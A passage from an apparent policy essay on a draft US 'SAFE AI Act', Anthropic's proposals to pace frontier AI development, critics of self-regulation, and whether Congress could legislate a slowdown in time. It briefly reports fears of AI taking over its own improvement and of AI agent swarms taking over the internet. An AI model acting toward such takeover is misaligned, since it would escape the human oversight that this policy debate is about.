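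The SAFE AI Act draft would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Amodei also turned to legislation in November, proposing speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement and measures to pace frontier development. That makes it less likely that Anthropic wanted only an exemption, though the wording could still favour a company already in the lead. Amodei still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", so Public Citizen would be asking Congress for much more than Anthropic would.

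Many safety advocates would probably accept a slowdown imposed by statute, since it would bind every American developer and none could opt out when it became inconvenient. But it wouldn't bind developers abroad, so less careful foreign companies might overtake the American ones. One of Anthropic's conditions for a useful pause is that companies in several countries take part.

A statute addresses antimonopoly advocates' complaint that companies would be deciding for themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the message of September's White House accord partly as "police yourselves". Khan responded by calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asking Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The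 regulation she sought needn't include a slowdown, though. Critics such as Wimbish and Dayen, who saw the fear of extinction as a panic, would first need better evidence that a slowdown was necessary.

A statute could therefore settle the dispute over who decides while leaving open whether AI is dangerous enough to slow down. It may also come too late. In September, Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right and Congress takes longer than that, each company will have to stop on its own or risk making an agreement that a court might find illegal.
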